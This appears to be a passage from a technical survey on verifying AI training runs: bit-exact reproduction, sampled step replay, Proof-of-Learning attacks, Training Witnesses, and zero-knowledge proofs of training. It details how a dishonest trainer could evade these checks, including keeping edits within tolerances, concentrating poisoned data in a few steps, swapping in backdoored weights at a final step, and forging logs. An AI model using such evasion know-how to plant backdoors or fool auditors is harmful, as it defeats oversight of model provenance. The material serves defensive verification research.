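In a longer demonstration, Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for 27.8 days of computing. Anyone can repeat the training steps on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers or ordinary CPUs and get bit-for-bit identical results. The researchers used 8-bit arithmetic because their reproducible 16-bit version was even slower. The loss drifted about 0.2 from that of a conventional 16-bit run.

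| System | What can change without changing the bits | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Megatron Core, as listed by Rhyner and colleagues | Nothing | 2% |
| CertiSum | Number of GPUs, division of work, AMD or NVIDIA | 11.8–60.5% on larger inputs |
| OPEN-1B | Type of processor | 5.2–6.8 times as long as ordinary PyTorch |

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem. That seems right for a laboratory repeating its own work on the same cluster. An outside verifier with different equipment can reproduce the run exactly only if the laboratory chose slower arithmetic before starting it.

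### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues showed in 2024 that a trainer could help a verifier using a different type of GPU reach the same weights. Their trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. The 64-bit results from different GPUs differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the difference.

Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records "down", and the auditor copies that choice and also gets 2. Copying every choice would cause a different error. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor with 1.9999 who also rounded down would get 1. When a value is already close to its rounded result, the trainer records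 "ignore", and the auditor rounds normally.

The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2. Every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU models gave identical weights. The trainer's work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as without rounding and logging, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. These figures may leave out the extra time needed for 64-bit arithmetic itself, which would be substantial for large models that normally train in 16 bits or fewer.

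Storage is the main limitation. Packing five three-way choices into each byte and compressing the file reduced the log to 91 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 18 MB for GPT-2. The 100-pass ResNet-50 run has about 78,000 steps, so its log would occupy roughly 7 TB. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, so nearly all of the log is unnecessary, but nobody could predict which values would need correcting. The researchers left training across several machines to future work.

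A dishonest trainer could also choose the recorded directions, which would let it pick among up to 2ⁿ slightly different models when n values are near a boundary. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let it plant an arbitrary backdoor, since each of those models would still be trained with the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

### Three standards of sameness

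A verifier who cannot get identical bits has to accept something weaker.

| Standard | What the verifier compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Digests of the weights | Needs matching equipment or slower arithmetic |
| Closeness within a tolerance | Weights or gradients | Leaves room for small deliberate changes |
| Similar behaviour | Test scores or sample outputs | Misses whatever the tests do not cover |

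*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining an open language model from its published recipe on Google's own chips. The new model matched the original on held-out tests, which is good evidence that the recipe works. Matching test results would not reveal a few extra training documents that made the original misbehave after a secret phrase, just as overall accuracy did not reveal Dahme's relabelled trucks.

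A tolerance is stricter, but its strength depends on how the verifier measures the difference between the two sets of weights. Suppose a model has a billion weights and an honest repeat of the run changes each by about 0.000001. The total distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) is then about 0.032. If the verifier accepts anything below 0.04, a cheater can add a change of 0.02 to a single weight, 20,000 times the honest difference, and still pass.

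A dishonest trainer can also make a large change to a weight by pushing it slightly in the same direction at every step. A push of 0.000001 per step adds up to 0.1 over 100,000 steps, whereas ordinary rounding errors vary in direction and partly cancel. A verifier who repeats each step from the trainer's own checkpoint measures only the push in that step, not the total change.

*OVIG* uses a narrower tolerance. It compares gradients, because the optimizer's scaling and clipping can hide a deviation in the weights. It also checks the differences at several percentiles, so that averaging cannot hide a large change to a few values. The researchers set the limits from honest repeated runs on different GPUs. With fixed training settings, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results.

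They then tested an attacker who knew the limits and tried to change particular predictions while staying inside them. The attacker never succeeded against *OVIG*, but beat each of three older methods, one of which compared weights after every step, in at least one setting. This is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they tried. *OVIG* is not designed to detect every deviation, and attacks on the optimizer state are outside its scope.

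### Repeating one step

A single step is far easier to reproduce than a whole run. The verifier starts from the trainer's saved checkpoint, so the step has no earlier differences to amplify. If the trainer was honest, their results can differ only by the rounding in that step. If the model fits on one machine, the verifier can also process each GPU's share of the batch in turn there and add up the gradients in the original order.

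The saving in computation is just as large. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat one step of OPEN-1B's training and about 2.4 years to repeat the whole run. These exact checks don't have to slow the trainer much. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) recorded every update of a two-billion-parameter model and replayed a random sample of them, which increased training time by at most 19%.

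## Auditing a run by replaying parts of it

Repeating a single training step takes little compute, so an auditor can check a long run by sampling it. During the run, the trainer saves the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data at many points, and publishes digests of these states and of the batches between them. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after the digests are published, using random numbers that the trainer could not have predicted, because a trainer who knew the choice beforehand could cheat on all the other steps. For each chosen step, the trainer hands over the saved state and the batch. The auditor confirms that both match their digests, repeats the step and compares the result with the next saved state.

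### The arithmetic of sampling

A false step is one that did not follow the declared code, data and settings. Suppose the auditor checks each step independently with probability p, and repeating a false step always exposes it. One false step then escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false steps all escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

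| False steps | Chance of detection at p = 1% | Share of steps to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 3 | 3% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

Sampling works well against a trainer who cheats often, for example by skipping work to save money, but badly against one who needs to falsify only a few steps.

Storage is the other difficulty. The auditor chooses which steps to check once the run is over, so the trainer has to keep every state the auditor might request. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the weights and two Adam averages take 840 GB at four bytes per number, and all the states of a 100,000-step run would take 84 PB. Saving one state per 1,000 steps reduces this to 84 TB, but the auditor then has to repeat 1,000 steps at a time, and k counts intervals that contain false steps instead of the steps themselves. An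 auditor who repeats one of the 100 intervals has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false steps scattered at random, but only a 1% chance if the trainer put all 300 in the same interval.

### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-Learning*, the first scheme of this kind for neural networks, was mainly a way to settle ownership disputes. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a model's real owner has a history of its training that a thief lacks. The owner saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and the indices and digests of the batches, then encrypts this log for the verifier and signs it.

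The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the owner says they were random, a statistical test checks whether they fit the stated distribution. If the owner started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. Without these checks, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random start. The verifier then reruns the training intervals in which the weights changed most, a few from each pass through the data, and accepts any result within a fixed distance of the recorded one. Jia and colleagues expected a forged log to contain unusually large jumps, and argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training.

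Zhang and others soon published forgeries that took less computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one of these attacks to work and found that a verifier could block another by checking shorter intervals. But they found two deeper weaknesses. If the tolerance is fixed, a forger can make every recorded change smaller than the permitted error. And a forger who knows that the verifier checks only the largest changes can make those genuine and invent the rest. Both attacks worked in tests on small image classifiers, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed.

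Choosing intervals at random removes the second weakness, because the forger can't steer the verifier to the genuine intervals. To address the first, Fang and colleagues scaled the tolerance to the size of each change. This stopped every known attack, but they could not prove that it would stop future ones. They also left open whether someone who has the final weights could construct a valid history with less computation than training takes, and suggested commitments as a promising defence.

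### Testing whether a model has just read its data

Unlike a thief, who wants to avoid the cost of training, a dishonest trainer has already paid it and wants to hide part of what happened. Choi and colleagues therefore set the stricter goal of withstanding a trainer willing to spend more on the deception than on the original run.

Their main test uses the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For each checkpoint, the auditor measures the model's error on 1% of the text that the trainer claims to have used since the previous checkpoint, and on text held out of training. If the claim is true, the gap between the two errors jumps at that checkpoint and later shrinks. The test needs no training, so applying it to the whole run takes only about 1.3% as much compute as the run. The auditor can then replay only the suspicious segments.

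Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The test exposed logs that joined two different runs and logs with checkpoints the trainer had invented by averaging. It could also flag a segment in which the trainer had skipped only 5% of the declared data.

Added data is harder to find, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. When the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment, the memorization test didn't detect it, but the weights changed by an unusual amount, so the auditor knew which segment to repeat. Neither check would detect a smaller addition to a few segments, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect inserted backdoors.

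They also suggest that an auditor who lacks the trainer's hardware could ask the trainer to rerun a segment while saving checkpoints closer together, repeating this on smaller segments until one is small enough to check.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure to settle disagreements between trainers. A client gives the same job to two companies. If they return different models, a referee with little computing power works out which one is wrong.

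For a run of 100,000 steps, each company might save 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and send their digests to the referee. The referee finds the first pair that differ, which narrows the dispute to 5,000 steps. Both companies repeat those steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 250 steps. Two more rounds narrow it to about 13 steps and then to one. Each company repeats about 5,300 steps in total, or 5.3% of the run.

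The disputed step consists of a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications. For each operation, the companies send a digest of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation where the digests differ. If the companies disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the model's definition. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation that both companies accept. The referee has to do a calculation only if they agree on the inputs but not the output, and that calculation takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

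The game works only if honest companies get bit-identical results. Arun and colleagues ensure this by fixing the order of additions, but only for jobs on a single GPU in 32-bit arithmetic. This made training a one-billion-parameter Llama model take 67% longer on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on an older T4. The client also has to pay for at least two runs, and at least one company must be honest. If both return the same wrong model, no dispute arises, and if they return different wrong models, the referee accepts one of them. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) contrast this need for an honest provider with checkpoint replay, which takes little computation but gives only statistical guarantees.

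Nobody is likely to train a frontier model twice for an audit, so the game may be more useful when a laboratory and an auditor get different results from the same segment. The auditor could take the place of the second company, and a third party could resolve the disagreement from the inputs to one operation, without receiving the whole model.

### Random intervals and deposits

*OVIG* uses random sampling to check a company that fine-tunes models for others. The company saves the training state at the ends of long intervals and publishes the digests on a blockchain. A committee then repeats intervals selected by a random value that becomes public only after the digests are published. The scheme assumes that most of the committee is honest. In tests on the language model Qwen3, saving a state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage and data transfer by a factor of 1,996. The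 whole scheme added 14.3% to the computation, and none of the tested attacks succeeded at that interval length.

The company also pays a deposit, which it loses if any sampled interval fails. Suppose it earns $100,000 for the job, would save $40,000 by cutting corners and has a 10% chance of getting caught. If the audit wrongly rejects 0.5% of honest jobs, a deposit above about $321,000 makes honest work more profitable. But if planting a backdoor were worth $10 million to the company, the deposit would have to exceed $95 million. Deposits are therefore a reasonable way to deter a company from cutting corners, but probably not from sabotaging the model.

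### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma sample during the run instead of after it, so the trainer doesn't have to keep an archive of old states. A program called the prover runs alongside the training job and does the following at each step:

1. Before the update, it records a short sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch.
2. After the update, it records a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new optimizer state.
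3. It derives a random number from these records and secret data. In 1% of cases, the number tells it to repeat the update and compare the results.

The trainer commits to a result before the prover uses a random number to decide whether to check it. To make a check possible, the prover copies the optimizer state to CPU memory during each step and recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones. If the step is not selected for a check, the prover discards the copy.

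The sketch keeps the recording fast. The prover multiplies each weight matrix W by a fixed, narrow matrix Q, whose l columns are perpendicular to one another. Changing a row of W by an amount δ leaves the sketch the same only if δQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must affect at least l + 1 entries in the row. If l is 41, for example, the sketch can miss a change to a 4,096-entry row only if the change affects at least 42 entries. Unlike an ordinary hash, the sketch can also tolerate small rounding differences, so a verifier using different hardware can compare a released checkpoint with the record.

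Each record contains the digest of the previous one and a signature from a key that the prover uses only once. The verifier checks that the weights at the end of each step match those at the start of the next. This helps catch the engineer who edits the weights in memory at step 55,000, between two saved checkpoints. An edit between steps would break the match unless the engineer had designed it not to show in the sketch. An edit during a step would make the record of that step false, and replaying the step might expose it.

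A verifier can also use the record to check whether the training data included a particular passage. The prover hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in each batch, where L is a fixed length. The verifier hashes the passage in the same way and looks for matches. If there are none, the passage was not in the declared batches. Like other exact-match methods, this one misses reworded copies, and it can rule out a passage only if the trainer declared all the training data.

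Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to two billion parameters, using at most two GPUs. The limit of 19% on extra training time applies to the two-billion-parameter model with its weights split between the GPUs. That setup also needed at most 11% more memory. They also swapped, added and removed training sequences. When they changed as many sequences as earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, the system caught the changes almost every time by replaying 1% of steps. In the same tests, the memorization method of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect additions.

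### A change confined to a few steps

In those tests, Liu and Sharma spread the altered sequences evenly over the run, which makes them easiest to catch by sampling. Suppose a trainer wants to add 300 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each. Adding one per batch makes 300 false steps, and replaying 1% of steps has a 95% chance of catching at least one. With ten per batch, the chance falls to 26%. If all 300 go in a single batch of four million tokens, they take up only 7.5% of it, and the chance falls to 1%. Research that Liu and Sharma cite found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs barely grows with model size.

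It is less clear that poison concentrated in one batch would work, because one update moves the weights only a little and later training may erase the effect. Choi and colleagues found that a model's advantage on text it has trained on fades as it trains on other data. Poison added near the end of training would have less time to fade, but they also found that models memorize less at that stage because the learning rate is low. Neither paper tests whether a few heavily poisoned batches can plant a lasting backdoor.

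Besides poisoning documents, a dishonest trainer can use a single false step to replace the weights with any others, including a copy that it has secretly fine-tuned for a thousand steps. Sampling 1% of the steps would miss the false one 99 times in 100. If the trainer made the replacement at the last step, no later training would weaken its effect. Sampling alone is therefore poor protection against a trainer that wants to plant a backdoor.

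A better rule would be to always replay the final steps and any unusually large updates, in addition to the random sample. A trainer could avoid a large update by splitting the replacement into smaller changes, but this would require more false steps, so the random sample would be more likely to include one.

The formula also assumes that a replay always exposes a false step, but Liu and Sharma prove a much weaker guarantee. During a replay, the prover compares the sketches, the optimizer states and one randomly chosen weight. In the worst case, an attacker changes only 42 weights out of two billion in a way that the sketch misses, and the single-weight comparison almost certainly misses them too. For 300 such steps, the guaranteed chance of detection is about six in 100 million. An attack this subtle may be impractical. When Liu and Sharma tried to alter the behaviour of a finished 100-million-parameter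 model without changing its sketch, the sketch detected every attempt they reported. The prover already recalculates all the weights during a replay, so it could presumably catch such changes by comparing all of them.

A trainer might also repeat the whole run until no false step is chosen for replay. Liu and Sharma count an abandoned run as a rejection and say that a false run would need 100 full attempts on average to pass. That figure is wrong when few steps are false. With k false steps, the average is 1/0.99^k attempts, which is 1.01 for one false step, 2.7 for 100 and about 20 for 300.

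### The prover on the trainer's machine

In most of the earlier schemes, someone other than the trainer repeats the chosen steps. In Training Witnesses, the trainer's own machine replays them, and the verifier checks only the signed record of the replays. The guarantee therefore depends on the prover running unaltered.

Liu and Sharma describe two ways to ensure this. In their formal analysis, a cryptographic proof shows that the prover ran correctly. The practical version they tested hides the signing secrets inside obfuscated code, which is deliberately hard to read. They assume that even a trainer who controls the machine's software, memory and storage can't extract, imitate or change it. Anyone who extracted the secrets might be able to sign a complete record of a run that never took place.

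The evidence for the assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI coding agent and asked it to produce a valid but false record, and the agent failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and they describe their protection for the surrounding Python code as best-effort. A laboratory could assign skilled engineers to forging a record for months. Keeping the secrets in a TEE might be safer, but an owner with the equipment used in TEE.fail could attack the TEE too.

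The verifier also needs the complete initial state. If training started from random numbers, the verifier could regenerate them from a seed. For a fine-tuning run, the verifier needs the base model, which a laboratory may not want to hand over. Liu and Sharma make no claim about what the initial weights contain, so a model fine-tuned from a backdoored base could pass every check even if the laboratory handed over that base. Jia and colleagues proposed requiring a proof for the base model as well, but this would help only if its trainer had kept one.

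### Replay at frontier scale

Access is a bigger obstacle than computing power to replaying steps of a large run, because the auditor needs the laboratory's weights, data and code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the calculations for one step, which take 1,024 GPUs about 3.3 seconds, would take an auditor with 32 GPUs under two minutes, and 1,000 steps would take about 29 hours.

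It is unknown whether the low overhead of Training Witnesses would hold on thousands of GPUs. Liu and Sharma found that the overhead grew fairly regularly as model size increased from 100 million to two billion parameters, but they measured it over only about 100 million tokens of training. Their replay also requires the optimizer state to match exactly, so a large cluster would need deterministic arithmetic.

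Interruptions may be a bigger problem. Large runs can stop every few hours, so a rule that treats every aborted run as a failure would reject nearly all of them. But if trainers were allowed to resume, they could crash the job whenever the prover selected a false step, then try again from the last good state. To prevent this, the verifier would have to receive each record as the prover writes it and treat any crash between a selection and its result as suspicious. Each change to the code would also need a new declared update program.

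All these systems were tested on fixed datasets. In reinforcement learning, an auditor could repeat an update from the recorded rollouts, but would also have to check that the model had generated them and that the trainer had not cherry-picked them.

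## Cryptographic proofs of training

An auditor who replays training steps needs the laboratory's weights and data, and a random sample can easily miss a single false step. A cryptographic proof of training would avoid both problems. The trainer performs extra calculations to produce a short file, which anyone can check in seconds without seeing the data or the weights. If even one step departed from the declared procedure, the trainer has practically no chance of producing a file that passes. The obstacle is that the extra calculations can take a thousand times as long as the training itself.

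### The statement that the trainer proves

The trainer publishes commitments to the training data, the starting weights and the final weights, called c_D, c₀ and c_T here. It also publishes the training algorithm A, with its settings and random seed. It then proves that there exist data D and weights θ₀ and θ_T such that

D matches c_D, θ₀ matches c₀, θ_T matches c_T, and A(θ₀, D) = θ_T

Proving only that some dataset matches the commitment and produces the final weights is too weak. A commitment is much shorter than a dataset, so a huge number of datasets match any given commitment, and some of them might produce the final weights even though nobody could ever find them. Proof systems for this purpose therefore establish the stronger claim that the trainer knows such data and weights.

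A proof system needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest trainer's proof passes. Soundness means that a trainer making a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns only that the claim is true. Cryptographers establish zero knowledge by showing that a program without the secrets could produce proofs that look just like real ones if it could choose the random challenges itself. A real proof therefore can't contain usable information about the secrets. A real trainer can't cheat this way because it doesn't choose the challenges.

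The data and weights stay hidden, but the training algorithm is usually exposed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public checking procedure essentially encodes the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

### Turning one training step into a proof

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the trainer first converts every weight and activation to fixed-point form. With a scale of 1,000, for example, 0.125 becomes 125 and 0.5 becomes 500. Their product is 62,500 at a scale of a million, so the trainer has to divide by 1,000 and round to return to the original scale, then prove that it rounded correctly.

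Matrix products make up most of a training step, and the usual way to prove them is the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the trainer claims that the row (1, 2, 3, 4) times the column (5, 6, 7, 8) gives 70. It numbers the four positions with two binary digits, x and y, and writes the row as 1 + 2x + y and the column as 5 + 2x + y. These formulas give the right entries when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers, which the checker uses as follows:

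1. The trainer adds up the products over both values of y, which leaves 17 + 28x + 8x². The checker confirms that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 17 and 53, add up to 70.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 3, where the formula gives 173. The trainer sends the formula for the products at x = 3, which is 77 + 18y + y². Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 77 and 96, which add up to 173.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 5, where the second formula gives 192. The trainer reveals the row and column formulas at this one point, 12 and 16, and their product is indeed 192.

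The trainer has already committed to the row and column with a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove a formula's value at one point without revealing the rest. To claim 71 instead of 70, it would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different quadratic formulas agree at most at two points, and the checker picks its point from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so the error almost certainly persists to the last round, where it conflicts with the committed values.

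A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. To check a whole matrix product, the checker first combines its rows and columns with random weights, so that one sum covers every entry. In practice, the trainer derives the challenges by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the checker doesn't have to send them.

Exponentials and other non-linear functions do not fit this method well, so the trainer uses lookup tables. A public table lists every permitted input with its correct output, and the trainer proves that each pair it used appears there. If the pairs it used are s₁, s₂ and so on, encoded as single numbers, and it used table entry tⱼ a total of mⱼ times, then

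Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

The trainer commits to the pairs and the counts before it learns the random number β. If any pair is missing from the table, the two sides differ for almost every β.

A single table would often be too large. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2025), which describes a system now called VeriLoRA, splits each input to the exponential into five digits and uses a table of 65,536 entries for each digit. In decimal, the same method turns e⁻³⁷ into e⁻³⁰ × e⁻⁷, so two tables of ten entries replace one of a hundred.

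The backward pass needs no new tools, because the gradients of a matrix product are two more matrix products and the derivatives of the non-linear functions have their own lookup tables.

Finally, the trainer folds the steps into a single proof. The proof for step 2 also shows that the proof for step 1 passed its check, the proof for step 3 does the same for step 2, and so on. The last proof covers the whole run and is no larger than the first.

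### Why proving takes so much longer than training

Xia and colleagues trace the computational overhead to several sources. GPUs have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, so each multiplication takes many ordinary integer instructions. Until very recently, provers did not use the special circuits.

The proof must also account for every intermediate value, including activations, gradients and table lookups. For one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. It fits on an 80 GB GPU only because it processes the layers one at a time. The trainer must also commit to all these values, and moving them in and out of memory takes more time.

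Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small adapter, saves less proving computation than one might expect. The adapter's own update takes little computation to prove, but its gradients depend on full forward and backward passes through the frozen model, and the proof has to cover those too.

### From logistic regression to language models

Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single layer of weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists their method's proving time as 600 seconds for a model with about 1,000 parameters, after more than an hour spent on commitments.

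*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which handles VGG-11, an image classifier with ten million parameters. The first version took 22 minutes to prove each iteration on a batch of 16 images, and Liang and colleagues give a later figure of about 15 minutes. Kaizen folds the iterations as they finish, so the trainer doesn't have to choose the number of iterations beforehand. In the first version, the proof was 1.36 MB and took about a tenth of a second to check, however long the run was. At 15 minutes each, though, 10,000 iterations would take more than three months to prove.

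VeriLoRA extended the method to language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On one A100 GPU, proving a low-rank fine-tuning step took between 122 and 249 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it without a proof. At these speeds, proofs for 10,000 steps would take one GPU 14 to 29 days.

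Even those figures are too low for a real job. They leave out the commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds. If the trainer had to repeat them in full at every step, 10,000 steps would take 32 to 93 days, although it could presumably reuse the part that covers the frozen weights. Liao and colleagues also measured steps with only one training example each, whereas the support assistant's job made two passes through 200,000 conversations. If the company trained an adapter this way, and proving time grew in proportion to the number of examples, proving would take one GPU about 565 days at the speed of the smallest model tested. Many GPUs could share the work, but it would still take an excessive amount of computation to document a job that took less than twelve hours.

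Akgül and colleagues report faster proofs in their system, Verifiable Fine-Tuning, which also connects the proofs more closely to the data. Their data manifest includes a quota for each source. For example, a company could promise that no more than 5% of the examples in each pass come from one publisher. The proof covers a running count for each source, so a run that exceeded a quota could not produce a valid certificate.

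The system also proves that the trainer followed the rule for selecting the examples in each batch. In public mode, anyone can recompute the selection from a seed. In private mode, the proof hides which examples the trainer chose. Proving the selection prevents the trainer from cherry-picking examples from the committed dataset, which a proof of the arithmetic alone would allow.

| System | Model | Proving time |
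|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes for the whole training |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes per iteration |
| VeriLoRA, 2025 | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per low-rank step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, 2025 | Language model of unstated size | 16.8–31.2 seconds per low-rank step |

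The last two rows are hard to compare. Xia and colleagues could not find the model size for Verifiable Fine-Tuning, which ran on two to four GPUs instead of one. Its steps cover 2,048 tokens and include AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer. Its simplified arithmetic also raised perplexity by 2 to 3%, so a company using it to get a proof would end up with a slightly worse model. Akgül and colleagues conclude that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today. That may be true for a short job with a small adapter, but their evidence does not cover training all of a model's weights.

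### Proving what a checkpoint does instead

Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed with zkLLMPoT, a system that proves how well a finished checkpoint performs on text that an auditor chooses, rather than proving the training steps. The auditor first fixes the measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token, and the range of acceptable results. The trainer then commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the test text only after that commitment. The trainer runs the model on the text, publishes the result and proves that the committed weights produced it.

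The weights must be fixed before the trainer sees the test text. Otherwise, the trainer could train on that text, and a good result might not reflect what the model had learned earlier. The auditor can also compare the model's errors on text about two groups of people as a simple fairness test, or look for an unusually low error on one document, which suggests that the model has memorized it.

Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training lasted. They estimate that checking takes less than half a second. Rather than timing complete proofs, they timed the main operations separately on synthetic values, interpolated some of the results, and added them up for each model. Committing to the weights takes roughly another two minutes per billion parameters, but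 the trainer only has to do this once.

Each figure also covers only 512 tokens, about a page of text, which is a small sample for judging a model. Proving a thousand such pages would take about 36 hours for the largest model, still far less time than proving its training.

Although the system's name includes the abbreviation for "proof of training", the result gives no information about how the trainer produced the checkpoint. A model trained on stolen data could pass, and so could a backdoored one unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of provenance or safety.

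Other designs fall between these two kinds of proof. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) avoid proving each iteration by showing that the model is close to the best fit for the committed data. This works better for logistic regression, which can have a single best fit, than for neural networks, which have many different good ones. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), ZkAudit proves the training and then lets auditors request proofs of further properties of the same committed data and weights, so an auditor could ask about a problem that nobody had thought of during training.

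### Could anyone prove a frontier training run?

Pretraining a frontier model takes far more computation than any job in the table, and most analysts have considered proofs impractical at that scale. One estimate put the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that this applies only to existing methods. They estimate that their design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about three years. They have not built it, and it depends on several assumptions.

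| Assumption | Why the design needs it | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a full description of each step | The proof needs a fixed procedure to check against | No tool converts ordinary training code into such a description |
| Repeated steps give identical bits | Values from a rerun must match the digests published during training | 1.6–8.2% slower on eight GPUs; no efficient method yet when GPUs split individual layers |
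| An auditor's device hashes the traffic between machines | The trainer could otherwise publish consistent digests for a run that never happened | No open device is fast enough, and the traffic has no stable format |
| The trainer can recover any step the auditor picks | The auditor picks steps only after the trainer has published the digests | Weights alone take 81 TB per 100 steps |
| The run is dense pretraining at one site | The sequence of calculations is then known in advance | Excludes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning |

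The trainer publishes digests of six sets of intermediate values per layer at every training step. When the auditor picks a step, the trainer reruns it on its own GPUs and feeds the values into a program that proves they match the digests and were computed by the declared procedure. The auditor sees only a digest of the procedure, so the model's design can stay secret.

Unlike the earlier systems, this one would check the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs actually performed. The program splits each number into its sign, exponent and fraction and verifies the rounding with whole-number arithmetic. The usual sumcheck protocol works only when the order of additions doesn't matter, so it can't be used here. Without it, proving every entry of a single matrix product in one layer would take 1,024 GPUs nearly 14 hours at the speed Peigné and colleagues assume.

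They therefore check a random sample of 4,605 entries out of about 33.6 million, which takes around seven seconds. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is one in 10²⁰. If only 1,000 entries are wrong, the sample misses them all about 87% of the time. The auditor also samples the steps, so a single false step will usually go undetected, as it does with replay. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method detects widespread cheating. Most of the large saving over earlier estimates comes from checking less, so this design does not offer the near-certainty that makes cryptographic proofs attractive.

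The price also depends on how much the auditor checks. Peigné and colleagues estimate that proofs for a $100 million run would cost $326,000, but that covers only ten full steps and many smaller checks of one operation or a few layers. If 1% of the steps were false, checking ten random steps would miss them all about 90% of the time. Their main security calculation assumes 1,000 steps, which would cost about $14 million at their price per step. Their estimate for a full step also counts only 2,048 tokens, whereas a batch in a large run contains millions, so proving a whole batch could cost considerably more.

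The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a full language model in floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done yet. A fundamental obstacle there would, according to the paper, force a redesign of the protocol. In *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a funding application on the site Manifund, one of the three researchers writes that the research would most likely fail because it might find only secure protocols that cost too much and affordable ones that attackers can defeat. The paper makes a reasonable case for funding the work, but a regulator could not rely on the method yet.

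### A proof compared with a signed attestation

With a complete proof of training, a verifier does not have to trust the platform that signs the records or the manufacturer of its chips. A false proof will fail even if the trainer owns every machine and controls every key. The verifier still has to trust the cryptography, the program that checks the proof, and the translation of the declared algorithm into equations. Because any extra document would have changed the final weights, the proof also rules out undeclared training data, which a commitment alone cannot do.

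A proof does not identify the trainer or show when the run took place, so the company would still need to sign it and enter it in a transparency log. As with replay, a backdoor in private starting weights could go unnoticed. If the run started from an open base model, the verifier can at least confirm that by computing the commitment c₀ from the published weights.

Like a signature, a proof of training does not show where the data came from. The quotas in Verifiable Fine-Tuning don't change this, because they rely on labels that the trainer attached. The proof can show that at most 5% of the examples carried a certain publisher's label, but not that the labels are correct.

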